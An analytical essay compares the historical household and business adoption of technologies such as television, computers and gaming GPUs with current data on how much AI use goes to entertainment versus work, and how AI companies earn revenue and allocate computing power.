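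Taxes and credit rules can't explain it either, because televisions faced much the same ones as other household goods. Governments that wanted to protect the pound held down consumer spending with a purchase tax of 50% or more of the wholesale price for most of the 1950s. They also required a large deposit on credit purchases, often half the price by the end of the decade. These measures had a big effect on sales of televisions as well as washing machines. Scott and Walker estimate that the removal of credit controls in July 1954 raised television sales by 41% and that the restrictions of February 1956 cut them by 32%.

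Taxes and credit rules help explain why Britain was so far behind other countries. In 1959 refrigerators were in 98% of American homes and 75% of Australian ones, though average income in Australia was about the same as in Britain. Scott and Pavlisa find that ownership rose quickly in the 1970s, when equal-pay laws raised women's wages and a lower sales tax replaced purchase tax. The share of British households with a refrigerator rose from 60% in 1969 to 96% in 1981. Many people who wanted a refrigerator in 1959 couldn't afford one, so the British record somewhat exaggerates how little people wanted to save labour.

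Plumbing better explains the slow spread of washing machines. Only 24% of American houses had running water in 1890, and washing by hand could mean carrying and heating fifty gallons of water. A powered tub was much less useful to someone who still had to fill it with a bucket. Radios needed no water, and early sets could run on batteries. By 1940, about 28 million American homes had a radio and about 29 million had electric light, according to US Census Bureau figures. But refrigerators don't need plumbing either, and in Britain they spread more slowly than washing machines, probably because of cost, small kitchens and daily milk deliveries.

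Broadcasting mattered at least as much as the sets. A television is worthless until someone transmits programmes, but one transmitter could serve a whole city without a wire to each house, while telephone companies had to connect their customers one at a time. Money for programmes also came quickly. The number of licensed American radio stations rose from 28 to 570 during 1922, and by 1923 makers and sellers of radio equipment were the largest group of station owners. One manufacturer, Atwater Kent, was soon spending $7,000 a week on a show to help sell its radios. When ITV, Britain's first commercial channel, went on air in September 1955, television sales rose by 58%.

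Van den Bulte's *New product diffusion acceleration* (2000) tests some of these explanations more widely, on 31 electrical household goods sold in the United States between 1923 and 1996. Once 5% of homes had them, products that relied on costly infrastructure (radio, black-and-white television, colour television and the mobile phone) spread faster than the others. So did products that began with several competing standards (the personal computer and the video recorder). Incomes, unemployment, population changes and the type of product accounted for nearly all the differences in speed.

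This makes it harder to argue that entertainment itself made people buy. Most of the products that spread fast were for entertainment, but they were also networked or came with a growing supply of things to watch, and the mobile phone spread just as fast when people used it mainly for calls. With only a few products in each group, statistics can't separate the appeal of entertainment from the advantages of broadcasting. Both probably mattered, since British families were willing to pay more for a television than for a washing machine when the two products were new to most of them.

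### Firms, armies and laboratories

Outside the home the order was different. Electricity powered streetcars and factories decades before it brought entertainment into many homes. In 1890 about 15% of American street railway track was electric, and horses pulled the cars on most of the rest. By 1902 the electric share was 97%. Electric motors supplied over half of the power for factory machinery by 1919, when only about a third of American homes had electricity. Radio broadcasting became popular a few years later, forty years after Edison opened his first power station.

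Computers took nearly as long to reach home entertainment. The US Army paid for ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, to calculate artillery firing tables, and engineers completed it in 1945. The Census Bureau took the first UNIVAC, an early commercial computer, in 1951, and General Electric began using another for payroll at a Kentucky appliance factory in 1954. Programmers at MIT wrote the game *Spacewar!* in 1962, but on a research computer that cost about $120,000. The first home games console, the Magnavox Odyssey, went on sale in 1972.

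With computer networks, too, the early money came from organisations. American Airlines and IBM had a national booking network, SABRE, running by 1964. The US Defense Department funded ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, which made its first connection between universities and laboratories in 1969. Entertainment later took over much of the traffic. YouTube opened in 2005, Netflix began streaming films in 2007, and by 2013 the two together accounted for about half of the data that North American homes downloaded at peak times, according to the network-equipment company Sandvine.

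Price explains much of this order. A UNIVAC cost more than a million dollars, so families couldn't buy one, whatever they wanted to do with it. Armies and large firms buy expensive new machines because they can spread the cost over a lot of work, and households buy them once the price has fallen. So we can learn little from the early history of computing about what households would have done with computers if the machines had been cheap from the start.

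### How video games helped pay for AI chips

Demand for entertainment can also pay for tools that scientists later use. A video game on a high-definition screen redraws about two million points at least thirty times a second. Graphics processors, or GPUs, do this quickly by running the same short calculation for thousands of points at once. Training a neural network, the kind of program behind modern AI, also consists mostly of simple multiplications and additions that a chip can do in parallel.

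Nvidia, founded in 1993, sold its early graphics chips mainly to PC gamers. In 2006 it introduced CUDA, software that let programmers use the same chips for other calculations. Six years later, three researchers at the University of Toronto trained the image-recognition system AlexNet in five to six days on two Nvidia gaming cards, which sold for around $500 each.

Gaming cards were cheap because so many gamers bought them. If a new chip costs $500 million to design, 20 million gamers can cover that for $25 each, but 20,000 laboratories would have to pay $25,000 each. Researchers who bought a gaming card benefited from design work they could never have paid for themselves.

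Nvidia's accounts show how completely its customers have changed since then. Its financial years end in late January.

| Period | Gaming revenue | Data-centre revenue | Total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year to January 2016 | $2.8 billion | $0.3 billion | $5.0 billion |
| Year to January 2020 | $5.5 billion | $3.0 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Year to January 2023 | $9.1 billion | $15.0 billion | $27.0 billion |
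| Year to January 2025 | $11.4 billion | $115.2 billion | $130.5 billion |
| Three months to October 2026 | at most $8.2 billion | $107.6 billion | $115.8 billion |

Gaming brought in more than half of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2016. In the latest quarter, data centres brought in about 93%, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) lists the remaining $8.2 billion under "edge computing", so gaming brought in at most that much. Some of the earlier gaming revenue came from people who bought graphics cards to mine cryptocurrency.

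Chips suitable for deep learning might well have become available without video games, only later. Companies such as Silicon Graphics had sold expensive graphics computers to engineers, film studios and the armed forces before gamers became the main market. Google started using its own neural-network chip in 2015, but it built that chip after AlexNet had shown that deep learning worked, and AlexNet ran on graphics cards that gamers had made affordable. The case shows that entertainment spending can speed up work on hard problems when both need the same hardware. It gives no reason to expect the same from entertainment products that need something different, such as a better feed of short videos.

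### The buyer and the use

In these cases, the kind of buyer is a better guide to how a technology was used than the kind of technology. People played games at home on the Apple II, a personal computer launched in 1977, while many firms bought one to run VisiCalc, a spreadsheet program released in 1979. Teenagers used Nvidia cards to play video games, and laboratories used them to recognise photographs. A forecast that assumed computers or graphics chips had one natural use would have been wrong about many of the customers.

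The part of this rule about firms is close to a truism, since they rarely buy machines to entertain their staff. The claim that households put entertainment ahead of saving labour is more interesting, but it has important exceptions. Microwave ovens spread as fast as radios had. In the United States, the refrigerator overtook the washing machine by 1940, although it was newer and more expensive, probably because it worked unattended. AI that saves people effort without supervision might sell better to households than the washing machine's history suggests.

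The rule also fails when a firm buys a technology to entertain other people. American streetcar companies built amusement parks at the ends of their lines so that people would ride there at weekends. Broadcasters and streaming services are firms too, and advertisers may pay for what a household watches. In the latest quarter, Nvidia earned $60.1 billion of its data-centre revenue from "hyperscale" customers, the giant cloud and internet companies. Some of them sell computing to laboratories and banks, and some recommend videos to billions of viewers, so knowing that a business bought a chip doesn't tell us what the chip is ultimately used for.

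AI also reached its users in a different order from computers. Organisations used computers for about three decades before families could afford them, whereas anyone with an internet connection could try ChatGPT for free from its first day. Households and firms have been deciding how to use AI at the same time, often with the same model.

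## What do people use AI for?

People mostly use general chatbots for advice, information and help with writing. On ChatGPT, the largest of them, entertainment probably accounts for 10% to 20% of messages, and that share is growing. When use is measured in tokens (word fragments) instead of messages, programming is far ahead and entertainment's share is probably falling. Entertainment's share can rise by one measure and fall by the other because a single instruction to a coding agent can take as much computation as several weeks of evening role-play.

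### What people asked ChatGPT in 2025

Chatterji and colleagues did the most detailed study of how people use ChatGPT. It drew on 1.5 million conversations from personal accounts, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. A language model sorted each message by topic, using up to ten preceding messages as context. The researchers didn't read users' messages, but they tested the sorting method on public chats that people had also labelled.

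In the year to June 2025, work-related ChatGPT messages grew 3.4-fold and non-work messages grew 8-fold, raising the non-work share from 53% to 73%. More than two-thirds of the growth in non-work use came from changes within groups of people who had signed up at the same time, rather than from the arrival of new users. People sent a larger share of personal messages the longer they had ChatGPT.

The study has 24 detailed topics. These are some of the largest, along with the ones closest to entertainment:

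| Topic | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| Looking up specific information | 18.3% |
| Editing or critiquing the user's own text | 10.6% |
| Tutoring and teaching | 10.2% |
| Translation | 4.5% |
| Computer programming | 4.2% |
| Creating an image | 4.2% |
| Greetings and chitchat | 2.0% |
| Relationships and personal reflection | 1.9% |
| Writing fiction | 1.4% |
| Games and role-play | 0.4% |

Games, role-play, chitchat and fiction add up to 3.8% of ChatGPT messages. Fully counting requests to create an image or find other media brings the total to about 9%. Both figures are inexact measures of entertainment, since some people write fiction for a living and plenty of "chitchat" is just someone typing hello. ChatGPT received about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, so even the smallest of these categories, at 0.4%, accounted for roughly 10 million a day.

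Earlier in 2025, Marc Zao-Sanders had reached a very different conclusion in his Harvard Business Review article *How People Are Really Using Gen AI in 2025*, which ranked therapy and companionship as the top use. He relied on posts from forums such as Reddit and Quora. People are more likely to post about a chatbot that helped them through a divorce than about one that fixed the grammar in an email, so forum posts are a poor guide to how common each use is. For ChatGPT, the message records are much better evidence.

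### What counts as "non-work"

Most of the 73% of messages classified as non-work were not entertainment. A model classified each message by whether it was likely to be part of "doing some work/employment". OpenAI's guide to the data gives a question about whether ice reduces pimples as an example of a non-work message. A student's chemistry homework also counts as non-work. Tutoring, health, fitness and beauty together made up about 16% of all messages, which is more than a fifth of non-work messages if none of them were for a job.

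The model had no information about the user's occupation, so it could also misclassify work as leisure. For example, it might label a novelist's request for a better villain name as leisure.

Sorting messages by topic can also undercount entertainment, because the topics describe what someone asked for and not why. A man who spends his train journey asking which footballers have played for both Milan clubs is passing the time, but his questions are counted as "specific information". Chatterji and colleagues also sorted messages by intent, into asking, doing and expressing. Expressing, which includes personal reflection, exploration and play, was 11% of messages. That is well over twice the share of the self-expression topics in the table, though some of the difference will be messages that say thank you.

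OpenAI's researchers wrote most of this study, and the company has a commercial interest in ChatGPT looking useful. But the independent Rutgers panel also found a lot of practical use.

### ChatGPT by September 2026

In OpenAI's monthly Signals data, non-work requests made up 67.8% of the total in September 2026, up about 19 percentage points since July 2024. This figure isn't comparable with the earlier figure of 73% because, as Rijo explains, OpenAI has since enlarged its sample and recalculated the earlier months.

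The mix of topics has changed a great deal, according to Rijo's analysis of the files:

| Topic | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Programming, mathematics and data | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Everything else | 24.3% | 37.1% |

"Everything else" covers looking things up, self-expression and a leftover group that includes unclear messages and questions about the model itself. *ChatGPT Data* (Southern, 2026) reports that about one message in five is for looking things up. That leaves about 17% for self-expression and the leftover group, compared with about 9% in the 2025 study. The method changed between the studies, so the comparison is unreliable, but Rijo also finds that people use ChatGPT more for chatting than they did two years ago.

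The use of AI for images has grown because of better tools as well as demand. OpenAI reported in August that images and other media had reached 7.8% of messages since it released a better image generator in April. In Brazil and Colombia, the share was more than 10%. People presumably liked funny pictures before April, but they made more of them once the tool improved, so another release could change the mix of uses again.

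The number of requests for help with code has probably grown, even though their share of messages fell from 13.5% to 4.6%. Total messages grew nearly sixfold between June 2024 and June 2025, so even with no growth since then, there would be about twice as many coding requests as before. By the same calculation, requests for images and other media are up at least 25-fold. ChatGPT has almost certainly grown since June 2025. OpenAI had 700 million weekly users in mid-2025, and its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion by late September 2026.

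Programmers have also moved to other tools. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) says that Codex, a coding agent not included in these figures, is probably drawing technical work away from the chatbot. Such a shift raises the personal share of the remaining ChatGPT use. If a programmer sends ChatGPT 50 work requests and 50 personal ones a month, then moves 30 of the work requests to a coding agent, her personal share on ChatGPT rises from 50% to 71%, even though she still sends 50 personal requests.

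The sample also excludes people who have deleted their accounts or refused to let OpenAI train on their chats. People who do elaborate romantic role-play have a good reason to refuse, so the figures may miss some of the most devoted of them.

Use also varies by plan. On Go, a cheap subscription, 57.6% of requests were unrelated to work in September 2026, compared with three-quarters on the free plan.

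### What people ask Claude

Anthropic publishes a similar series, the Anthropic Economic Index, about its own model, Claude. Claude has a reputation as a tool for programmers, and its users use it more for work. In the March edition, Anthropic (2026) reports that personal use rose from 35% to 42% of conversations on Claude's website and app between November 2025 and February 2026. Coursework fell from 19% to 12%, which leaves work unchanged at about 46%.

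The school calendar explains part of that change. Coursework fell by 12 percentage points in countries where students were on holiday and by 5 points where they weren't, according to the trade site PPC Land. Anthropic also advertised during the Super Bowl in February, which brought in many first-time users. So newcomers seem to explain some of the rise in personal use on Claude, whereas on ChatGPT most of it came from people changing their habits.

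Coding also moved from Claude's website and app to Anthropic's API, which lets other companies' software call the model. After August 2025, the share of computing and mathematical tasks fell by 18% on the website and app and rose by 14% in the API. Chatbot data alone would suggest that technical work was becoming a smaller part of Claude's use.

The June edition, for which Anthropic (2026) sampled conversations hour by hour, shows that much personal use is ordinary. 新智元's *Anthropic最新报告摸透全球打工人* (2026), a Chinese account of the findings, puts personal use at about 35% of conversations on weekdays and nearly 50% at weekends. Requests for recipes jump at six in the evening, people later ask what to watch, and at about five in the morning they ask how to get to sleep. Emotional support, medical questions and investment advice gain most at weekends. People using Claude's coding tool also do more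 game development then, so some programming is for fun too.

### Role-play, teenagers and British adults

People who want to role-play can use an app built for it, so the heaviest entertainment use is not on general chatbots. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 users of Character.AI, 244 of whom donated their chats. These contained 4,363 sessions and 413,509 messages, or about 95 messages a session. Only about 12% of those surveyed gave companionship as their main reason for using the site, but around half described their chatbot as a friend, companion or romantic partner. People may start for amusement and come to see the chatbot this way later, or they may be reluctant to say that they came for company. The users who donated their chats are probably keener than most.

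Two surveys of American teenagers seem to contradict each other. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Common Sense Media, 2025) surveyed 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17 and found that 72% had tried an AI companion and 52% used one at least a few times a month. The Pew Research Center's *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* surveyed 1,458 teenagers of the same ages that autumn and found that 64% used any chatbot, with 59% using ChatGPT and 9% using Character.AI.

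The most likely explanation is that teenagers in the first survey counted ordinary chatbots they had talked to in a friendly way. If so, the 72% is weak evidence about the use of apps made for companionship. Pew's questions about purpose are more useful. *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) found that 54% of teenagers had used chatbots for help with schoolwork, 47% for fun or entertainment and 12% for emotional support or advice. These surveys came before Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats in November 2025, so the share of teenagers who use it has presumably fallen since.

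The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes a survey of 2,028 adults in Britain, in which 33% had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the previous year, 8% did so every week and 4% every day. Most of them used general assistants like ChatGPT for this. The 33% could include someone who once asked a chatbot how to comfort a grieving friend, so surveys that ask whether people have ever done something are a poor guide to how many do it regularly.

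A use can be rare in message logs but common in surveys because logs count messages and surveys count people. Suppose every user sends 300 messages a year, and a third of users each send three about loneliness. A third of users would then have used AI for emotional support, but those messages would make up only about 0.3% of the total.

### Role-play and programming on OpenRouter

OpenRouter lets developers and hobbyists use hundreds of models through one account. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), which OpenRouter produced with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, analysed more than 100 trillion tokens that passed through the service. An automatic classifier labelled a random sample of about 0.25% of prompts to produce the breakdown by use.

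Programming grew from about 11% of OpenRouter's tokens in early 2025 to more than half by late that year. But role-play accounted for about 52% of the tokens on open-weight models, which anyone can download. Those models handled about a third of OpenRouter's tokens by late 2025, so role-play on them was about a sixth of the total. Role-play on other models would add to that.

Even a sixth is far above the 0.4% on ChatGPT. OpenRouter attracts people the big chatbots serve badly, including role-players who want a cheap model with few restrictions on what its characters can say. Its data leave out everyone who goes straight to ChatGPT or Claude, so they probably overstate role-play's share of all AI use, while ChatGPT's logs understate it.

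Aubakirova and colleagues also measured usage in tokens. Programming prompts on OpenRouter often ran to more than 20,000 tokens, because developers' software sends the model large parts of a program along with the request, while a person roleplaying with a fictional character sends a sentence or two. If the study had counted requests, programming would have had a much smaller share.

### One day measured six ways

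A woman might give an AI agent a coding task in the morning and role-play with a chatbot in the evening. The numbers in this example are invented but plausible.

The coding task takes one message. The user spends ten minutes writing it and checking the result, while the agent works for two hours. At each of its 200 steps, the agent reads 50,000 tokens of code and notes and writes 500, for a total of 10 million tokens read and 100,000 written.

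In the evening she sends 60 messages over an hour and a half. Each is 30 tokens long and each reply is 150, so the chatbot writes 9,000 tokens, which takes it about three minutes. It reads far more than that. The app has to send the model the whole story so far with every new message, plus a 1,000-token description of the character. On her *n*th message the model therefore reads:

1,000 + 180(*n* − 1) + 30 tokens

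It reads 1,030 tokens for the first message and 11,650 for the last. Over all 60 messages that comes to about 380,000.

Suppose the coding model costs $0.50 per million tokens read and $20 per million written, and the smaller role-play model costs $0.10 and $1.

| Measure | Role-play | Coding task | Role-play's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages she sends | 60 | 1 | 98% |
| Minutes of her time | 90 | 10 | 90% |
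| Minutes the AI works | 3 | 120 | 2% |
| Tokens written | 9,000 | 100,000 | 8% |
| Tokens read and written | 390,000 | 10.1 million | 4% |
| Cost | $0.05 | $7.00 | under 1% |

She has spent nearly all of her time with AI on entertainment and nearly all of the money on work. Researchers would classify her as mainly a role-player if they counted messages, and as mainly a coder if they counted tokens.

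The result depends on the kind of entertainment and the kind of work. If she had spent the evening generating videos, the computing cost could easily have exceeded that of the coding task, and a count of text tokens would not have included it. If she had asked the chatbot twenty quick questions about a spreadsheet instead of using an agent, role-play's share of messages would have dropped to 75% and its share of the cost would have risen sharply.

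*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, agents at the company were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Anthropic sells these agents and uses them more than almost anyone, so few other offices will look like this yet. But as agents spread, measures based on messages or human attention will miss more and more of the work AI does.

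### How much of it is entertainment?

A generous count puts entertainment at about 27% of ChatGPT messages in September 2026. It includes all images and other media (8.8%), all self-expression and leftover messages (about 17%) and perhaps another 1% for fiction. That is too high, since it includes photos of broken boilers, conversations about a failing marriage and messages that nobody could classify. The narrow count of 3.8% from 2025 is too low, because it left out every picture made for fun, and people now make far more of them. A fair range is probably 10% to 20%, plus an unknown number of idle questions classified as information. The trend is clearer than the exact share, as pictures and chat have both gained while writing and technical help have lost ground.

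Claude's share is probably lower. More of its conversations are for work, and much of the personal use that Anthropic describes is practical.

None of these studies measures minutes of use across products. Role-play sessions are long, so entertainment's share of the time people spend with AI could be well above its share of ChatGPT messages, especially if we include Character.AI and similar apps. There isn't enough evidence to estimate its share of time, or to say with confidence whether that share is rising or falling.

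The best available estimate by tokens comes from OpenRouter, where role-play accounted for a sixth or somewhat more in late 2025. Role-play's share across all AI use is probably lower, because OpenRouter's customers are unusual and companies' own use has grown quickly. Its share has probably also been falling, since programming grew from 11% of tokens to more than half, leaving less than half for everything else. The amount of role-play could still have grown, because total traffic on OpenRouter rose several times over during the same period.

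Entertainment probably accounts for an even smaller share of spending on text models, since role-players can use cheaper models than programmers need. But this spending covers only the computing. Someone whose role-play uses five cents of computing an evening may also pay a monthly subscription or look at adverts, and either could bring in much more than that.

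## Which uses earn the money and get the computing power?

OpenAI and Anthropic earn much more from AI used for work than from AI used for entertainment, and in 2026 OpenAI moved computing power from entertainment to its business products. Meta and Google earn far more than either company by holding people's attention, though mostly with feeds, search pages and adverts that existed before chatbots. Whether entertainment gets more of AI's computing power in future depends mainly on how scarce processors remain and how cheap AI becomes to run.

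### The argument from infrastructure costs

In January 2026 Kommers and Holtzman predicted that entertainment would become a primary business model for the big AI companies. Their argument starts with the size of the bill. Companies such as Nvidia and Oracle had agreed to supply OpenAI with 20 gigawatts of computing power over ten years, which needs about as much electricity as 20 nuclear reactors produce. The cost would be roughly $1 trillion, at a time when investors valued the whole of OpenAI at $500 billion. Workplace tools might never earn enough to cover this, because an AI revolution in office work was "still hypothetical". Entertainment already had large markets, and Kommers and Holtzman give rough yearly revenue for six of them:

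| Market | Yearly revenue |
|---|---|
| Video games and other interactive media | $450 billion |
| Short videos, such as TikTok | $190 billion |
| Long videos, such as Netflix | $115 billion |
| Publishing | $90 billion |
| News | $85 billion |
| Music streaming | $20 billion |

These add up to $950 billion, but most of that money goes to studios, game makers, publishers and platforms that already have an audience. If AI companies captured 5% of the total, they would earn about $48 billion a year, slightly less than OpenAI's annualized revenue in late 2026. Businesses are a larger potential market. Employers worldwide pay tens of trillions of dollars a year in wages, and 1% of that would be several times the $48 billion from entertainment.

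The prediction therefore depends on businesses not buying enough AI. Kommers and Holtzman partly accept this, writing that companies will feel more pressure to sell entertainment if workplace tools struggle. They also thought the shift to entertainment had begun, citing Google's image generator Nano Banana, Meta's video product Vibes, and a deal between OpenAI and Disney over the video app Sora.

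### Sora from launch to closure

OpenAI introduced the Sora video model in early 2024 and launched the app in September 2025. People could put themselves into the videos, and Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* reports that OpenAI hoped to start a social network this way. The app topped Apple's chart and reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had. Altman defended it as a possible source of money for building AI that could do science. Later that year, Disney agreed to license more than 200 of its characters for AI videos and invest $1 billion in OpenAI.

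But the number of daily users fell by more than half after peaking at around a million shortly after launch, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. By January, downloads had dropped 45%.

In March 2026 Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications, told employees that the company was "orienting aggressively" toward productive uses and pausing its "side quests", as Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* reports. A week later OpenAI announced that it would close Sora. The last day for the app and website would be 26 April, and the last day for the service that let other companies' software use the model would be 24 September. OpenAI had already moved Sora's processors to a new model, code-named Spud, for coding and business products. The Sora team had proposed training another model to make videos inside ChatGPT,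 but OpenAI decided this would cost too much. The Disney deal collapsed before any money changed hands.

Legal risk may also have been a reason, because OpenAI hoped to sell shares to the public. The app exposed OpenAI to copyright claims, and celebrities' estates had complained about unauthorised videos.

Sora's closure is only weak evidence about demand for AI video in general. At the time, its best model ranked 19th on one leaderboard, well behind models from Google, xAI, Kling and ByteDance, which created TikTok. Some people who stopped using Sora may have switched to a better video generator.

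### What Sora cost

Estimates of Sora's daily cost range from about $1 million to $15 million. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* gives the lower figure, citing Wall Street Journal reporting, but that figure is a loss, so the full cost was somewhat higher. Forbes published the higher figure in November 2025, based on an analyst's estimate that a ten-second clip cost about $1.30 and an assumption about how many clips people made.

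The Forbes figure is probably much too high. At $1.30 each, $15 million pays for about 11.5 million clips a day, so with a million daily users, everyone who opened the app would have had to make eleven or twelve. *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, also from DeepLearning.AI, cites an estimate that OpenAI spent just over $9 billion on computing in 2025, or about $25 million a day. Sora would have used 60% of that while OpenAI was also running ChatGPT for hundreds of millions of people and training new models. OpenAI was using more computing by the end of the year than at the start, so Sora's share would have been lower than 60%, but still implausibly high.

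Even the $1 million is approximate, because most of Sora's revenue came from people who paid for a general ChatGPT plan. If someone subscribes for $20 a month, writes reports all week and makes two videos on Sunday, there is no obvious way to decide how much of the $20 to credit to Sora.

Closing Sora ended a loss of $1 million a day, which was small compared with OpenAI's adjusted operating loss of about $118 million a day in the third quarter of 2026. The processors Sora had used were probably worth more to OpenAI than the savings, because it could use them to serve customers who paid more.

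### Revenue from businesses and consumers

Since the closure, OpenAI's business revenue has grown much faster than its consumer revenue. The company's total revenue rose from $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $10 billion in the third. 孙 (2026), in *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿*, reports that business revenue doubled between the two quarters while consumer revenue rose by 20%, and that each now supplies about half of the total.

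If businesses and consumers each paid $5 billion in the third quarter, businesses paid about $2.5 billion in the second and consumers about $4.2 billion, which matches the reported total of $6.7 billion. Businesses therefore accounted for about three-quarters of the growth.

An earlier statement is harder to reconcile with these figures. IT之家's *7月环比增32%，弗莱尔称OpenAI企业业务收入已超消费者业务* (2026) relays a CNBC report that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told shareholders in August that business revenue had already overtaken consumer revenue. She said consumers had supplied 60% of revenue at the start of the year. In July, business revenue grew by 32% and consumer revenue by 20%. That growth would have raised the business share only from about 38%, its level in the second quarter, to 40%. OpenAI may have counted the categories differently in August, so an even split is the safer estimate.

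Anthropic took in more money and depends more on businesses:

| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10.0 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Growth since the second quarter | almost 50% | 47% |
| Adjusted operating result | loss of $10.9 billion | profit of about $2.5 billion |
| Share of revenue from businesses | about half | about 80% |

The revenue gap is partly due to accounting. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) notes that Anthropic includes sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. Anthropic's adjusted profit leaves out pay in shares and some charitable charges. With those included, it made an operating loss of $567 million.

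The 80% comes from EMARKETER's *Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI*. EMARKETER expected 5.4% of American internet users to use Claude each week in 2026, compared with 30% for ChatGPT. Anthropic's prospectus, the document it published before selling shares, breaks down its revenue. According to Sacra's company profile *Anthropic* (2026), about 11,900 customers that each spent at least $100,000 in a year supplied 74% of revenue, and some 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest. In the first nine months of 2026, 79% of revenue came from charges based on how much customers used, and 21% came from subscriptions. With usage charges, Anthropic earns more when a customer gives an agent a longer task, without needing another user.

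However, business revenue is a poor measure of work on hard problems. Sacra notes that Anthropic hasn't reported any commercially significant revenue from scientific research. Businesses probably buy mostly ordinary work, such as software and documents.

Scientific projects can also be valuable without costing much to run. In one biology project, about 950 Claude agents used 210 million tokens to search datasets for 21 hours and helped identify an enzyme system whose function scientists are still investigating. Anthropic's list prices in late 2026 ranged from $2 per million tokens read by a cheaper model to $50 per million written by an expensive one, so a customer would have paid between about $400 and $10,500. That excludes training the model, the scientists' time and later laboratory work, but it suggests that a project like this needn't compete with entertainment for many processors.

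### Advertising and the consumer half

Most of OpenAI's consumer revenue comes from subscriptions. ChatGPT had nearly 100 million paying users in the third quarter, after adding 22 million. Excluding advertising, consumer revenue averaged about $18 a month per paying user.

In January, OpenAI announced ads for ChatGPT's free plan and its $8-a-month Go plan. Fortune (2026) reports that Google had said two days earlier it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app. Anthropic ran Super Bowl commercials promising to keep Claude free of ads. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put ChatGPT's advertising revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of August, less than 200 days after the ads launched. At that rate, ads would have supplied about 2.5% of the company's revenue in the third quarter.

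ChatGPT's annualized ad revenue had doubled to $2 billion before the holidays and reached $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales on 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). An annualized figure scales up revenue from a short period to a full year, so a busy shopping weekend can inflate it. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI aimed for $2.5 billion in ad revenue by the end of the year. If that meant money received during 2026, the company will fall well short, because the annualized rate was below $1 billion until late August.

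Ad revenue can come from uses other than entertainment. For example, a mattress company might pay to appear below a question about back pain. As a very rough estimate, entertainment earned OpenAI between $0.5 billion and $1 billion in the third quarter, or 5% to 10% of its total revenue. This assumes that consumer revenue divides in the same proportion as ChatGPT's messages, of which perhaps 10% to 20% are entertainment. The estimate would be too high if people who pay mainly for help at work make funny pictures only because their plan includes them.

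Companion apps earn much less than OpenAI. The analytics company Appfigures estimated in August 2025 that they would take in about $120 million that year through Apple's and Google's app stores. OpenAI earned almost that much a day in the third quarter of 2026. The estimate is a year old and leaves out subscriptions sold on websites, but ChatGPT probably earns more from entertainment than all the companion apps combined.

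### Companies that already sell attention

Older internet companies earn far more from selling attention to advertisers than AI companies earn in total. In the third quarter of 2025, Meta reported $50 billion of advertising revenue and Google reported $74 billion. Their combined total was more than four times what OpenAI and Anthropic earned in the third quarter of 2026. ByteDance is private, but press reports put its 2024 revenue at about $155 billion, much of it from advertising on short-video apps.

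These companies already use a lot of AI to choose which videos and adverts people see. If we count those systems, holding attention has been one of AI's most profitable uses for years. But most of the money comes from audiences and advertisers the companies had before they could generate videos, so we can't use those earnings to estimate how much they could make from AI-made entertainment.

Meta earned about $14 per user from advertising in that quarter, or around $57 a year. At the $2 billion annual rate before the holidays, OpenAI was earning less than $2 a year from each of its roughly 1.1 billion non-paying users. If it earned a quarter as much per person as Meta, ads would bring in about $16 billion a year. That may be optimistic, since Meta's figure is for people who use its apps daily, while OpenAI counts anyone who uses ChatGPT once a week. OpenAI still has a strong reason to try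 to narrow the gap, and it can earn more from ads by keeping people on the service longer.

The attention companies are also trying to sell more to businesses. Meta hopes to win corporate customers for its AI models and agents (Estrada, *Meta's CFO Susan Li has a new AI customer in mind*, 2026). Google's cloud business was doing well in October while its ad sales grew more slowly, according to the newsletter *AI to ROI News & Analysis* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026). Meta would probably be less interested in selling AI to businesses if generated entertainment were clearly the best way to pay for data centres.

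So far, Kommers and Holtzman's prediction has not held, mainly because businesses bought much more AI than the two thought likely. The pressure they described could return. OpenAI still spends about twice what it earns. At the end of November, its annualized revenue was about $50 billion, the same as two months before, and its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Advertising grew quickly over the same months. If business sales stay flat, advertising and entertainment will look more attractive.

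### How a company divides scarce processors

When a company can't get as many processors as it wants, making a profit isn't enough for a product to keep its share. The company earns most by giving each processor-hour to the use with the highest return:

return per processor-hour = (revenue − costs other than computing) ÷ processor-hours used

Suppose a company has 1,000 processor-hours a day, pays $2 for each and can't get more this month. All the numbers here are invented.

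| | One video clip | One coding task |
|---|---|---|
| Processor-hours | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Revenue after costs other than computing | $0.05 | $5.00 |
| Return per processor-hour | $0.50 | $10.00 |
| Profit per processor-hour after paying for computing | −$1.50 | $8.00 |

If the company moves 300 processor-hours a day from video to coding, it gives up 3,000 clips and the $150 they bring in. It can complete 600 more coding tasks, which bring in $3,000. Its computing bill stays the same, so it is $2,850 a day better off.

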